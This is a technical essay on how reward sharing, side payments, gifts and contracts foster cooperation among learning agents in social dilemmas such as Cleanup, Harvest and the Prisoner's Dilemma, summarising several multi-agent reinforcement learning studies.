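In Commons Harvest, the orchard recovered in all five runs once the share of reward that agents kept fell to 29 per cent. Willis and colleagues therefore put *s*\* between 0.29 and 0.33, which means a *w* of 0.33 to 0.4. In Cleanup they put it between 0.25 and 0.29, or a *w* of 0.4 to 0.5. Agents in both games could keep about twice the 14 per cent that a team reward would leave them, but they still had to give away more than two-thirds of what they earned.

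In a recording of Cleanup from the end of the selfish stage, three agents clean the river at the start, leave as soon as apples appear, and return only when pollution has stopped the apples growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleans full time. It picks no apples and gets all its reward from its share of what the others pick. If each agent keeps 25 per cent of its own reward, it receives an eighth of every other agent's. Six agents who picked 4,613 apples between them, in equal numbers, would then end up with about 673 each, and the cleaner with about 577.

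Language models can fall into the same roles. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of GPT-6 Luna played an open-ended version of Cleanup and wrote notes for themselves after each trial. One noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river and could rely on the others to clean. Another agent in the same group had cleared 49 polluted cells and eaten nothing. With reward exchange at a *w* of 0.5, the second agent would have received the reward from a sixth of the first agent's harvest, or 6.5 apples.

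A high total reward doesn't prove that agents have learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which selfish agents in Harvest first ruined the orchard and later learned to knock each other out of the game. The orchard then recovered because fewer agents were picking. To check what their own agents had learned, Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and cooperative agents in every proportion and ran 225 episodes of each mix. In Commons Harvest, the selfish agents typically took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperative ones held back more. Each additional cooperator raised the group's total reward, but an individual agent always earned more by defecting, so the game is a social dilemma. Cleanup was also a social dilemma. Both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but the cooperative ones started when pollution was lower.

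### A dilemma that wasn't one

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the group's reward. Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was the better strategy even for an agent that cared only about itself, although the game looks like a dilemma. With five agents, a green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4, while a red one gives 1. But eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and the eater also gets 0.4 whenever anybody eats one of those.

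Agents trained with PPO learned this strategy only when the group grew gradually. A lone agent gets 2 points from a green mushroom, and in a group of two, each agent gets 1, so the agents had learned to eat green mushrooms before the immediate reward became unattractive. Agents that trained as a group of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. They did not learn to connect eating a green mushroom with rewards that came many steps later.

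When the researchers mixed the two kinds of agent, the group earned most with one red-eater, which violates the first condition for a social dilemma. An agent was also generally better off eating green. Selfish agents can therefore do badly as a group because they fail to learn, even when their interests don't conflict.

### Why a team reward can train worse

Willis and colleagues compared ways of sharing reward among agents that had trained alone and then went straight into groups of seven. Agents that kept all their reward did not learn to cooperate. Agents with a team reward did, as did agents that kept the proportion *s*\*. The agents that kept *s*\* earned the most in both games, even though a team reward removes every conflict of interest. Agents that kept slightly more than *s*\* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The researchers recommend *s*\* because agents that keep more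 may not learn to cooperate if they have already become selfish.

The likely reason is that agents struggle to tell which of their own actions helped, which is also the explanation Xu and colleagues gave for their total-welfare group. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the harvests of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount from one episode to the next. Under a team reward, the other six harvests add fluctuations 2.4 times as large as those from the agent's own harvest. With a *w* of 0.4, the two are about equal. A team reward also gives an idle agent the same reward as a busy one. The idle agent would still gain by helping but may never notice, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

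Partial sharing is not an advantage in every game. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built faster versions of nine environments and trained agents with PPO at five values of *w*. The table gives the average returns in six of the environments.

| Game | *w* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
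| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Cleanup, even agents with a *w* of 0.25 did better than those with a team reward. As in McKee and colleagues' experiment, agents with a target angle of 45° did badly in Cleanup, with a return of only 51.

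The open version of Harvest fits the earlier estimate less well. Willis and colleagues needed a *w* of at most 0.4 in Commons Harvest, but the agents of Guo and colleagues were still far below the best result at 0.5. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, since Willis and colleagues increased *w* gradually and gave every agent its own network, whereas the main SocialJax runs used a single network for all agents. Walls may also matter. A single greedy agent could ruin the harvest for everyone in the open orchard. When the patches were split between two rooms, a greedy agent usually emptied one room and then had to find the entrance to the other, so severe damage took more than one such agent.

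In Gift Refinement, an agent that gives a token away triples it for the recipient. If all tokens are worth the same, giving should benefit the giver once *w* exceeds 1/3, yet agents with a *w* of 0.75 earned far less than those with a team reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is particularly strong in this game. Since giving should already have benefited agents at 0.75, they may also have had trouble learning to give.

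Sharing reward did help in their mushroom game, unlike in Externality Mushrooms. Their game has different regrowth rules, so it may be a real dilemma. But sharing also makes the right choice easier to learn. An agent that eats a blue mushroom instead of a red one gives up 1 point and gives the others 3, so when *w* is above 1/3 it gets a larger reward immediately, without having to discover a delayed benefit.

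A team reward used only as a training signal can also leave agents with very different harvests. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trained four agents to maximise the group's total reward in a Harvest game where two of them started closer to the apples. Those two earned more than the others. If the agents had actually split their rewards equally, all four would have ended up with the same amount.

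### How precise the estimates are

The gap between the two estimates of *s*\* depends on where Willis and colleagues set the threshold for significance. In Cleanup, agents that kept 29 per cent earned less than those that kept 25 per cent (*p* = 0.06). Under the more common threshold of 0.05, this difference would not have been significant, and both games would have had the same *s*\*. Five runs are too few to settle a difference this small, and the researchers acknowledge that more seeds or longer training might change the values.

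Each stage continued from the last, so agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached the lower values of *s*. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra training. It cannot explain all of the improvement, because agents that kept their whole reward did not learn to cooperate in the separate runs.

The results are compared with what PPO could find, which may be well below what is possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents never matched the total that one agent earned alone. Under a team reward, all seven would have been better off if one had played as it did alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. Another algorithm might find better ways for seven agents to cooperate, and those might require a different amount of sharing.

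Whether an agent loses reward by cooperating can depend on which trained agents represent cooperation. Willis and colleagues found that an agent in Commons Harvest always did better by defecting, but in the open version tested by Guo and colleagues, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. Faster simulation should make it easier to check such results with more seeds, and SocialJax trains agents at least 50 times as fast as Melting Pot on the same hardware.

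### Learning how much to share

With equal exchange, someone has to choose *s*, and everyone uses that value throughout the game. Designers can instead vary how much reward the agents share during training. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, had a "team spirit" setting that its developers raised by hand from 0.3 to 1, which increased *w* from 0.08 to 1.

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) let agents learn how much reward to share. Each agent controls its own row of the transfer matrix and starts by keeping 99 per cent of its reward. The goal is to lower the price of anarchy, so that even the worst equilibrium is close to the best possible outcome. Nobody can calculate it for a complex game, so the researchers derived an upper bound that applies only near the agents' current behaviour as they learn. Each agent can estimate its own part of that bound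 from whether its results are getting worse.

In the version for reinforcement learning, an agent changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the change for a random number of training steps, τ. It then compares its average return before the trial with its average return during it:

$$\hat\rho_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{G_{\text{before}}-G_{\text{trial}}}{\tau}+\epsilon\right),$$

where ε is a small constant. If returns fell, the agent moves its shares in the opposite direction to the random change, by an amount that grows with the estimate. If returns rose by enough, it leaves the shares as they were before the trial. The rule resembles "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player sticks with an action that went well and changes one that went badly. The agents need to tell each other only their rewards.

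One example is a traffic network with four drivers and two routes. The drivers split evenly and take 65 minutes each. If the city adds a shortcut between the routes, all four use it and the trip takes 80 minutes. This effect is called Braess's paradox. These times arise, for instance, if each route has one road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it and another that always takes 45 minutes, and the shortcut joins the two roads that slow with traffic. A driver who leaves the even split to take the shortcut then saves 15 minutes but delays two others by 10 minutes each, so drivers keep to the even split only if *w* is above 3/4. Selfish learners ended up with 80-minute trips, while drivers using D3C came close to the best possible average. D3C also shortened the average trip in 1,000 random networks with the same paradox.

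In Coins, agents using D3C came close to the best total reward. But they sometimes became more selfish and took each other's coins before learning to cooperate again. In Cleanup with five agents, a team reward always led to two agents cleaning while three ate. With D3C, the agents took turns and each ate some apples. Both the group and its members earned more than selfish learners did.

These results don't establish that a selfish agent would choose to follow the rule. Gemp and colleagues show that agents are better off when all use D3C than when none do, but an agent might do even better by keeping all its reward while the others share theirs.

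### Sharing with neighbours as conditions change

Agents may need to share more at some times than at others. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced LToS, a method that gives each agent an upper and a lower policy. At every step, the upper policy sets what proportion of the agent's reward goes to each neighbour, and it learns to maximise the total reward of all agents. The lower policy chooses the agent's actions to maximise the reward the agent has after transfers. Training alternates between the two policies.

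The first test of LToS used a corridor with a goal in the middle and one at each end. Two agents start near the middle. Selfish agents both run for the middle goal, which only one can win, and average a reward of about 0.5. With LToS, one agent began by giving all its reward to the other. Neither then gained by racing for the middle, because the recipient would get the reward whoever won. Both went to the ends and earned close to 1.

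In a larger game with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food, an agent gets 1 point for eating. Attacking another agent gives the attacker 2 points and takes 4 from the victim, so an agent does better by not attacking once *w* exceeds 1/2. The second test was a simulated city in which 36 agents each controlled the traffic lights at one intersection. A third used real traffic data from a network of 33 intersections in Shenzhen.

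| Method | Food game: reward per step | Simulated city: red lights per intersection | Shenzhen: red lights per intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Learned shares | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Learned shares brought agents much closer to the limit, while fixed shares made little difference. Most traffic lights kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, and the least during the busier one. Yi and colleagues conclude that heavy traffic requires closer cooperation between neighbouring lights.

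The shares may also have helped by carrying information. The lower policy takes as input how much its neighbours are giving, so a change in a neighbour's share can signal a change in traffic. The upper policies are trained to maximise the total reward, so LToS assumes that somebody wants the whole network to do well. That fits a city that owns all its traffic lights, but not companies that each want to maximise their own profit.

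### Trading shares in each other's reward

Self-interested agents could instead buy stakes in one another. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested this with two learning agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round, mutual defection gave −2, and an agent that defected alone got 0 while the other got −3. Here *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so each can keep up to two-thirds of its own reward. The researchers compared several arrangements:

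| Arrangement | Result | Total per round |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defect | −4 |
| Compulsory equal division | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Each round, agents share equally if both choose to | Both defect | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in steps of 50 per cent | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in steps of 10 per cent | Both cooperate | −2 |

Letting agents choose each round whether to share failed because an agent could refuse to share in the same round it defected. Trading shares worked as a commitment, because an agent that had swapped half its reward for half of the other's could get it back only if the other agreed to reverse the trade. Learning was slow, and with 50 per cent steps the agents drifted towards mutual defection before they discovered the benefits of trading. With 10 per cent steps, they seemed to do well when they kept about 40 per cent of their own reward,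 much less than the two-thirds they could have kept.

In a small version of Cleanup, one agent started by the river and the other by the apples. Before each episode, both proposed a proportion of reward to keep, and the higher proportion applied to both. The agent by the river learned to clean while the other picked apples. This didn't happen without sharing, but it was unclear whether the result was stable. One agent also learned to clean in a group of three. Kölle and colleagues left open whether agents could always settle on a stable set of shares, and they suggested adding a broker to set prices. In their experiments, every share had the same price. The comparison in SocialJax covers equal exchange, but not D3C, LToS or share trading.

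### Sharing only during training

Training with shared reward can also prepare agents for a game in which they keep everything they earn. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, divided agents into random teams at the start of each training episode and drew a random transfer matrix for the members of each team. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the matrix, with more noise for some agents than for others. An agent that did not know whether another was a teammate had to judge from the other's behavior. In later tests, the agents shared no reward, and they all knew this.

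The main game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. An agent that cooperated lost 2 units of reward and gave the other agent 4, so cooperating in a single round increased its reward after sharing when *w* was above 1/2. With Baker's random matrices, *w* is above 1/2 for an agent in about four out of ten training episodes. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with each other when sharing stopped. They defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without random sharing learned to defect every time.

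Reciprocity depended on differences in what the agents knew. When both agents saw the same noisy matrix, they learned to defect. Agents with separate but equally noisy views cooperated, but often let an agent that always defected exploit them. Reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared reward almost equally and knew it. Baker improved stability by giving each agent a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by an earlier version during training.

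Agents could also judge others by reputation. In a three-player version, one agent watched a second play against a third, and played against the second only in the last round. The observer defected more often if the second agent had always defected than if it had always cooperated. But agents remembered reputations less reliably when the test included a longer history with several partners.

In a survival game with three agents and enough food for two, pairs formed alliances and kept the third agent away from it. The group had fewer deaths than a group of selfish agents, but in some conditions a single agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of them. Baker also tried the method in Cleanup and Harvest, where random sharing was enough for agents to learn to cooperate even when they could see the transfer matrix perfectly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty about the matrix had been essential.

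## Payments tied to particular actions

A villager who pledges a neighbour 40 per cent of all the wood they harvest also gives away wood that the neighbour did nothing to protect. A side payment is more selective because it is a transfer that depends on which actions agents take. For example, the villager could promise the neighbour 2 units of wood for holding back from logging.

In the forest, holding back costs a villager 1 unit and gives the neighbour 3, so both gain from any payment between 1 and 3. More generally, a payment *p* for cooperating leaves both sides better off when

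$$c < p < b .$$

In a social dilemma, cooperating raises the group's total, so *b* is larger than *c* whenever cooperation is costly. Some payment can therefore always make cooperating worthwhile, if those who benefit are willing to fund it.

Side payments suit agents who would lose by sharing a percentage of all their rewards. The villager with 10 extra units of wood ends up with 11 units without a contract, but only 9 under an agreement to keep 60 per cent. If each villager instead promises to pay the other 2 units for holding back, both hold back, the payments cancel out, and the richer villager ends up with 13.

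Payments also avoid the heavy sharing that large groups need. In the public goods game with a hundred players and a multiplier of 1.5, players who share equally can keep at most 1.5 per cent of their reward if contributing is to be worthwhile. A contributor loses 0.985, and each of the other 99 players gains 0.015. If each of them promises to pay the contributor 0.012 for contributing, the contributor receives 1.188, which more than covers the loss. Everyone then contributes and ends up with 1.5. As with agreements to share reward, though, a player would do better by promising nothing and relying on the other 98 to pay.

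Payments tied to particular actions require someone to decide which actions earn a payment and, unlike with reward sharing, to check who took them. In an apple orchard, picking does no harm when a patch is full but great harm when it is nearly empty, so whoever writes the payment contract must set the threshold. Agents that share reward have a reason to find that threshold themselves. Payments can also weaken concern people already have, as the fines at the Haifa day-care centres may have done.

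### One unit for cooperating

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay the other 1 unit for cooperating. In this game, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2. The table shows the payoffs with and without these promises, and adds a larger promise of 1.5.

| | No promises | Each promises 1 | Each promises 1.5 |
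|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −2, 1 | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1, −2 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

With promises of 1, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but only a weak one. Either action gives a player 0 if the other cooperates and −1 if the other defects. The payment exactly offsets what a player loses by cooperating, so the player has no reason to prefer either action. With promises of 1.5, cooperating is better by half a unit whatever the other player does.

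A selfish player has a reason to make such a promise, because the other player's cooperation is worth 2 units to them and a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to secure it. If the other player has promised nothing, promising 1.1 raises a player's payoff from −1 to −0.1. If the other player has promised 1.5, the same promise raises it from −0.5 to 0.4.

### How promises can backfire

These promises can only reward the other player's cooperation. In 2005, the economists Jackson and Wilkie showed that players who can attach payments to any outcome may use them to gain an advantage, and that the group can end up worse off than if nobody could promise anything. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with an asymmetric version of Chicken.

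| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total is highest, at 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 units if that happens. The payoffs in that cell become −19 and 22. Going straight is now better for the first driver whatever the second does, so the second has to swerve to avoid a crash. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0 instead of 2, and the first never pays the 20 units. The promise commits the first driver to going straight, as throwing the steering wheel out of the window would. If the second driver made a matching promise at the same moment, going straight would be dominant for both and they would crash.

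Promises of this kind can also undermine cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because choosing what to promise can become a Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Suppose a villager who logs beside a restrained neighbour gets 5 units of wood instead of 4, and the other payoffs in the forest stay the same. If each villager promises the other 2.1 units for holding back, both hold back and get 3. One villager could instead promise to pay the neighbour 10 units if they hold back themselves, which commits them to logging, and 1.1 units if the neighbour holds back. The neighbour then holds back, because that brings 1.1 units and logging brings only 1. The villager who made the new promises gets 3.9 units, but the total falls from 6 to 5. If both villagers make these promises, both log and get 1 each.

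### Small promises over many rounds

One remedy would be a final vote in which any player can cancel all the promises. Geffner and colleagues prove that this would work, but they consider it unrealistic because it lets players cancel other people's binding contracts. They propose building up the promises gradually instead:

1. Each player promises payments for particular outcomes. What a player promises in one round can't exceed a small cap for any outcome.
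2. The promises become public and binding.
3. Everyone votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes no, the players choose their actions with the promises made so far in force.

With a cap of 1 unit, the first driver in the driving example would need twelve rounds to make going straight dominant. The second driver could vote to stop after the first round, when swerving is still the first driver's best response to someone who goes straight.

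The same procedure can produce a fairer division. In another example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, both get 0. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3. If their choices differ, both lose 2. The second player won't choose B without a payment. A single promise of slightly more than 1 from the first player would make B the second player's better response to B, but it would leave the second player with about −2, which is worse than the 0 they get when both choose A.

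With promises capped at 1 unit per round, the first player can promise another unit in each of six rounds, so that the players get 4 and 3 if both choose B. If either departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both choose A. Carrying out this threat remains an equilibrium because a player who switches from A to B alone loses 2, and one round of promises can change that by only 1.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, players can reach any division of the highest possible total in this way, provided everyone does better than in an equilibrium of the original game. However, carrying out the threat can hurt the player who made it. If the first player stopped promising after four rounds and the second chose B, they would get 6 and 1. Both would prefer that to the result of A, so the first player might doubt that the second would choose A.

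The proof also shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and players may disagree about how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split. They add that bad equilibria can't be much worse than those of the original game, since anyone can end the promises after one small round.

### Experiments with people

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a simple form of side payment in which each player offers an amount for the other's cooperation, both see the offers, and then they play. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested this with a game in which one player gained 3 by defecting against a cooperator and the other gained 4. Each therefore had to offer at least as much as the other would gain by defecting. If both offered one unit more, cooperating became the dominant strategy for both.

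Cooperation rose from 26 to 50 per cent, according to Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, who then ran a harder test. In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives the players 40 and 52, and mutual defection gives 28 and 24. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 52 or 60, and the cooperator gets 8. If the first player offers 12 and the second offers 16, the payoffs become:

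| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **First defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Each player now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, but still does better by defecting if the other defects. The offers have turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the players must also trust each other to cooperate.

Charness and colleagues tested three games in nine sessions of 16 students each. For each game, two sessions allowed offers and one did not. Participants played 25 rounds for money, with a new random partner from a group of four each time. The middle columns of the table show how often individuals cooperated. The last three columns show how often both players cooperated after making offers that should in theory lead to cooperation.

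| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers | Both cooperate: equal offers | Both cooperate: offers narrow the payoff gap | Both cooperate: offers widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 54% | 77% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 18% | 68% | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 43% | 35% | 32% | 23% |

Offers led to more cooperation in every game. An offer that left the recipient exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator was less effective than one that made cooperating the better option. Charness and colleagues compare the first kind of offer to giving someone nothing in a bargaining experiment, where the recipient can punish the other person's greed by rejecting the deal at no cost. People were also more likely to cooperate when the other player offered them more, but the amount they offered the other player made no significant difference.

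Equal offers led to mutual cooperation most often, even though the games were asymmetric and equal offers left the payoff gap unchanged. Narrowing the gap made people more likely to cooperate only when they gained from it. They seemed to dislike paying more than the other player, more than they disliked inequality in general. The researchers recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science, so other people might find it harder to choose suitable offers. Without offers, however, these students cooperated about as often as people in other experiments.

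### Gifts and learned incentives

Learning agents have to discover both what to pay and how to respond to payment. In 2020, Lupu and Precup gave agents an extra action, called gifting, that transfers some of their own reward to others. Unlike an offer in Varian's scheme, a gift does not depend on what the recipient does.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that such gifts can't change the equilibria of a game that agents play once. If player *i* gives *g*ᵢ and the gifts are split equally among the other *n* − 1 players, player *i*'s payoff changes by

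$$-g_i+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j .$$

Player *i* controls only the first term, so giving nothing is always better. A villager who receives a gift from a neighbour still gains a unit by logging, so gifts can't resolve the forest dilemma.

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues used the earlier Stag Hunt, in which a lone hunter loses 2, and riskier versions in which it loses 6 or 10. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the chance that the other will hunt is above 75 per cent in the original game, and above 88 or 92 per cent in the riskier versions. In the riskier versions, agents that could give gifts during training learned to hunt together more often, and by the end they had stopped giving. The researchers attribute this to early gifts reducing the risk of hunting. But the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so it doesn't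 make hunting a better choice in any single round. The benefit must come from how gifts affect the course of learning. In repeated play, an agent can also make its behaviour depend on past gifts, which creates new equilibria.

Agents also struggle to learn when to give. In a two-player Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave and collect 10. A payment of 2 to the agent at the lever would leave both better off. But the payment changes that agent's behaviour only after many rounds of training, and the paying agent's learning algorithm counts only rewards within a single episode, so the payment registers as a pure loss.

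To solve this problem, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced LIO. Each LIO agent has one network that chooses its actions and another that decides how much to pay the others for theirs. The agents play an episode, learn from their rewards and the payments they received, and play again. Each agent then adjusts its payments according to how the others' learning affected its own reward in the second episode. If η*ᵢ* stands for the settings of agent *i*'s payment network, θ*ⱼ* for those of agent *j*'s action network and *J*ᵢ for agent *i*'s expected reward from the environment, the direction of the adjustment is

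$$\nabla_{\eta_i}J_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_j}J_i .$$

The first factor measures how a change in payment alters what agent *j* learns, and the second measures how that affects agent *i*. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary payments.

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate these effects exactly. In experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in the Escape Room and came close to the best division of labour in Cleanup. An agent that rewards others in this way needs a model of how they learn. LIO agents can estimate this model by watching the others, but they need to observe or estimate what the others see, what they do and what rewards they receive.

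### Contracts between learning agents

LIO agents can change their payments at any time, so a recipient can't rely on a promise. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) lets one agent propose a binding contract before play, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In its Prisoner's Dilemma example, which has the same *b* and *c* as the promise example above, the contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. This makes cooperating the dominant strategy, and both agents prefer signing to the mutual defection that would follow if either refused.

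The researchers proved that if a single agent can propose any contract, and every agent can see the full state of the game, then all equilibria without empty threats achieve the highest possible total reward. But the proposer takes all the gains from the contract. In the forest, the neighbour would get 1 unit without a contract, so they have no reason to reject a deal that leaves them with 1. The proposer can ask for a signing fee of 2 units and end up with 5. If several agents can make proposals, the result may not hold, because an agent may use its own contract to improve its position before another agent proposes one.

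In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the terms of each contract and left the agents to choose only the size of the payment:

- **Harvest.** An agent pays the others up to 10 points for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples within five squares.
- **Cleanup.** The others pay an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of pollution it removes.
- **Emergency Merge.** An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars where two roads join. It loses 100 points at every step until it gets through, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance pays each car according to how far behind it the car is when it passes the junction, and cars still ahead pay the ambulance.

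In the traffic game, the cars would never agree to let the ambulance pass for nothing, because they would lose time. A payment lets the ambulance share some of its much larger gain with them.

The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents. A standard learning algorithm often failed to find good contracts in Harvest and Cleanup, because agents judged proposals before they had learned how to behave under them. The researchers solved this by training agents under random contracts before letting them propose and accept contracts. In the three games above, agents trained this way almost always earned at least as much as agents under a single controller, and more than agents that could only give gifts. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the orchard was so large that selfish agents rarely interfered with each other.

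These results depended on a person knowing which actions to tie payments to. The rule about four apples within five squares already contains much of the solution to the Harvest dilemma. Willis and colleagues' agents had to learn when to leave an apple alone, because their contract specified only the proportion of reward that each agent kept.

### Rewards, fines and the group's total

A fine that goes to another player leaves total reward unchanged, but people often punish each other in ways that reduce it. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compared punishment with reward in a simulated population of 50. Members played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 2 while the cooperator got −1. Some cooperators also gave up 1 unit to punish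 defectors or, in a separate simulation, to reward other cooperators. Members tended to copy those who earned more.

Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced higher social welfare. When punishment took more from its target but no more from the punisher, cooperation rose and welfare tended to fall. For example, a punisher who meets a defector would get −1 without punishing, and the defector would get 2. If the punishment takes 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the defector, they end up with −2 and −1, so their total falls by 4.

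Part of reward's advantage comes from the model's assumption that recipients get more than givers spend. If spending 1 unit gives the recipient 3, two cooperators who reward each other each spend 1 and receive 3, so they would gain even if nobody were tempted to defect. This gain disappears with an ordinary transfer, where the recipient gets exactly what the giver spends.

Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that pays for the incentives. Rewards and punishments of equal strength and efficiency produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions. Welfare wasn't always highest when cooperation was highest. When the institution had to spend about 1.4 units to deliver 1 unit of reward, welfare peaked with about half the population cooperating, because the cost of getting more cooperation was greater than the benefit.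 *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) likewise notes that stable outcomes with similar amounts of cooperation can differ greatly in welfare once the costs of maintaining cooperation are included.

### Payments that adjust to the reward scale

A fixed payment stops working if the rewards grow enough. If every payoff in the forest rises tenfold, an agent that holds back gives up 10 units, and a promised payment of 2 no longer makes up for that. Sharing the same proportion of reward still works, because *s*\* depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*.

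*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* introduces a payment method called DRIVE that adjusts automatically. After each step:

1. An agent whose result was at least as good as it expected tells its neighbours how much reward it got.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

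Suppose one villager keeps logging and gets 4 units a season while the neighbour holds back and gets 0. The neighbour responds with a payment of −4, which leaves the logger with 0 and the neighbour with 4. With such payments in place, if the neighbour holds back, a villager gets 3 for holding back and 0 for logging. If the neighbour logs, the villager gets 4 for holding back and 1 for logging. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change that. For two villagers, the result is the same as if each gave the other their entire harvest.

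With more agents, DRIVE no longer works as a transfer. If a logger exploits three neighbours who each have an average of 0, the logger loses 4 but each neighbour gains 4, so the total reward rises by 8. This is acceptable in a training signal, but villagers couldn't make the same payments in wood. Using only the lowest reply does keep the penalty from shrinking as the group grows.

The researchers tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They compared it with LIO, inequity aversion and MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did best in Coins and Harvest. They then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways, including a gradual fivefold increase and a fall to about 2 per cent of the original value. DRIVE's results barely changed, except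 for brief dips when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE's results got worse in almost every case, sometimes falling below those of agents with no incentives. LIO remained effective under all the changes in the four-agent version of Coins but not in the other games.

DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. An agent could claim a low average to reduce another's reward and increase its own. The theory also assumes that agents are alike. If they differ, an agent that naturally earns more than its neighbours could look like one that exploits them, as with inequity aversion.

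### Language models and their own contracts

Language models can both write contracts and respond to them, and the same model can use several methods of cooperation without being retrained. This let Tewolde and colleagues compare payment contracts with three alternatives in a benchmark called CoopEval. The models were instructed to maximise their own points, so the results are little evidence of whether they care about others.

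The models played four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. The public goods game was the three-player version described at the start, with a multiplier of 1.5. In a short Traveler's Dilemma, two players each named a price from 2 to 5. In the Trust Game, one player chose whether to invest and the other chose whether to share the returns. If the first invested, sharing gave both players 10, while keeping everything gave the second player 20 and the investor nothing.

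There were four families of mechanism:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator act for them. Its plan is public, and it might, for example, cooperate only if everyone uses it.
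- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

The models chose a mediator the same way they chose a contract. Each model wrote a proposal, voted for every proposal it approved of, decided whether to use the winning one, and then chose an action.

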